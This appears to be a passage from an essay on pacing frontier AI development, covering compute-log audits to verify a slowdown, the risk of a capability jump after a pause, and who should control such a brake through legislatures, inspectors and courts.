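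Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify a slowdown. Each company would log everything it does with its chips, auditors would inspect the logs, and the company would publish the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the chips serve customers. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

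Outside inspection also conflicts with secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason in a race, but the removal means that rivals who want to know whether Anthropic has slowed down must trust METR or demand their own inspectors.

Amodei believes that competition can also encourage caution. When someone chooses Anthropic over another company because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the other company why. After a few such messages, he says, the other company becomes much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to let its rivals overtake it. Amodei also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

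Amodei also considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Vinge made the same argument, and it also applies to Amodei's speed limits, although a smaller sacrifice should be easier to agree on.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

Critics of a pause say that progress would catch up in a rush once the pause ended. Yudkowsky and colleagues described the mechanism in 2010, though they were not discussing pauses. If hardware improves for years before anyone writes powerful AI software, a glut of computers may be ready to run many copies of it at high speed.

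Suppose AI's ability would normally double every year, reaching four times its starting level after two years. If research stops for those two years while companies keep buying chips, ability might jump to nearly that level soon after the pause ends. It would probably not be higher than it would have been without the pause. But people would have had two years less experience with the stages in between, and Amodei's case for slowing down depends on studying models at those stages.

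The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during it. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that abandoned the slowdown could more than triple its research computing power overnight by moving chips from serving customers back to research. A speed limit would lead to a smaller jump than a halt because research never stops, and governments could lift any limit in stages. The risk of a jump is therefore a good reason to avoid ending a pause suddenly, but a weaker reason to avoid slowing down.

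### Who controls the brake?

A body that could stop AI development anywhere in the world would be extremely powerful. If it kept the most advanced AI for itself, the usual political checks might not restrain it, and its control could become the kind of bad lock-in it was meant to prevent.

The companies also have a conflict of interest over slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that preserves everyone's position would look much less prudent to a company that is behind.

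The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies should have to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. This would stop a company from keeping its best model to itself. Mowshowitz understands the motive but fears perverse incentives. For example, a company might release a dangerous model early so that it could start using it. Altman, too, thinks limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement matter more than giving everyone access first.

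A better safeguard is to divide control. A legislature could set the limits and an expiry date, several independent groups could inspect the companies, and courts could hear appeals. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't edit its supervisor's findings before they reach the regulator, whereas Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

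How much power the controller needs also depends on the limit. Inspectors would need access to only a handful of businesses to enforce a 90-day wait at today's leading companies. Enforcing a permanent worldwide ban would require finding every data centre capable of breaking it, and the number of those would grow as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,000 in five years.
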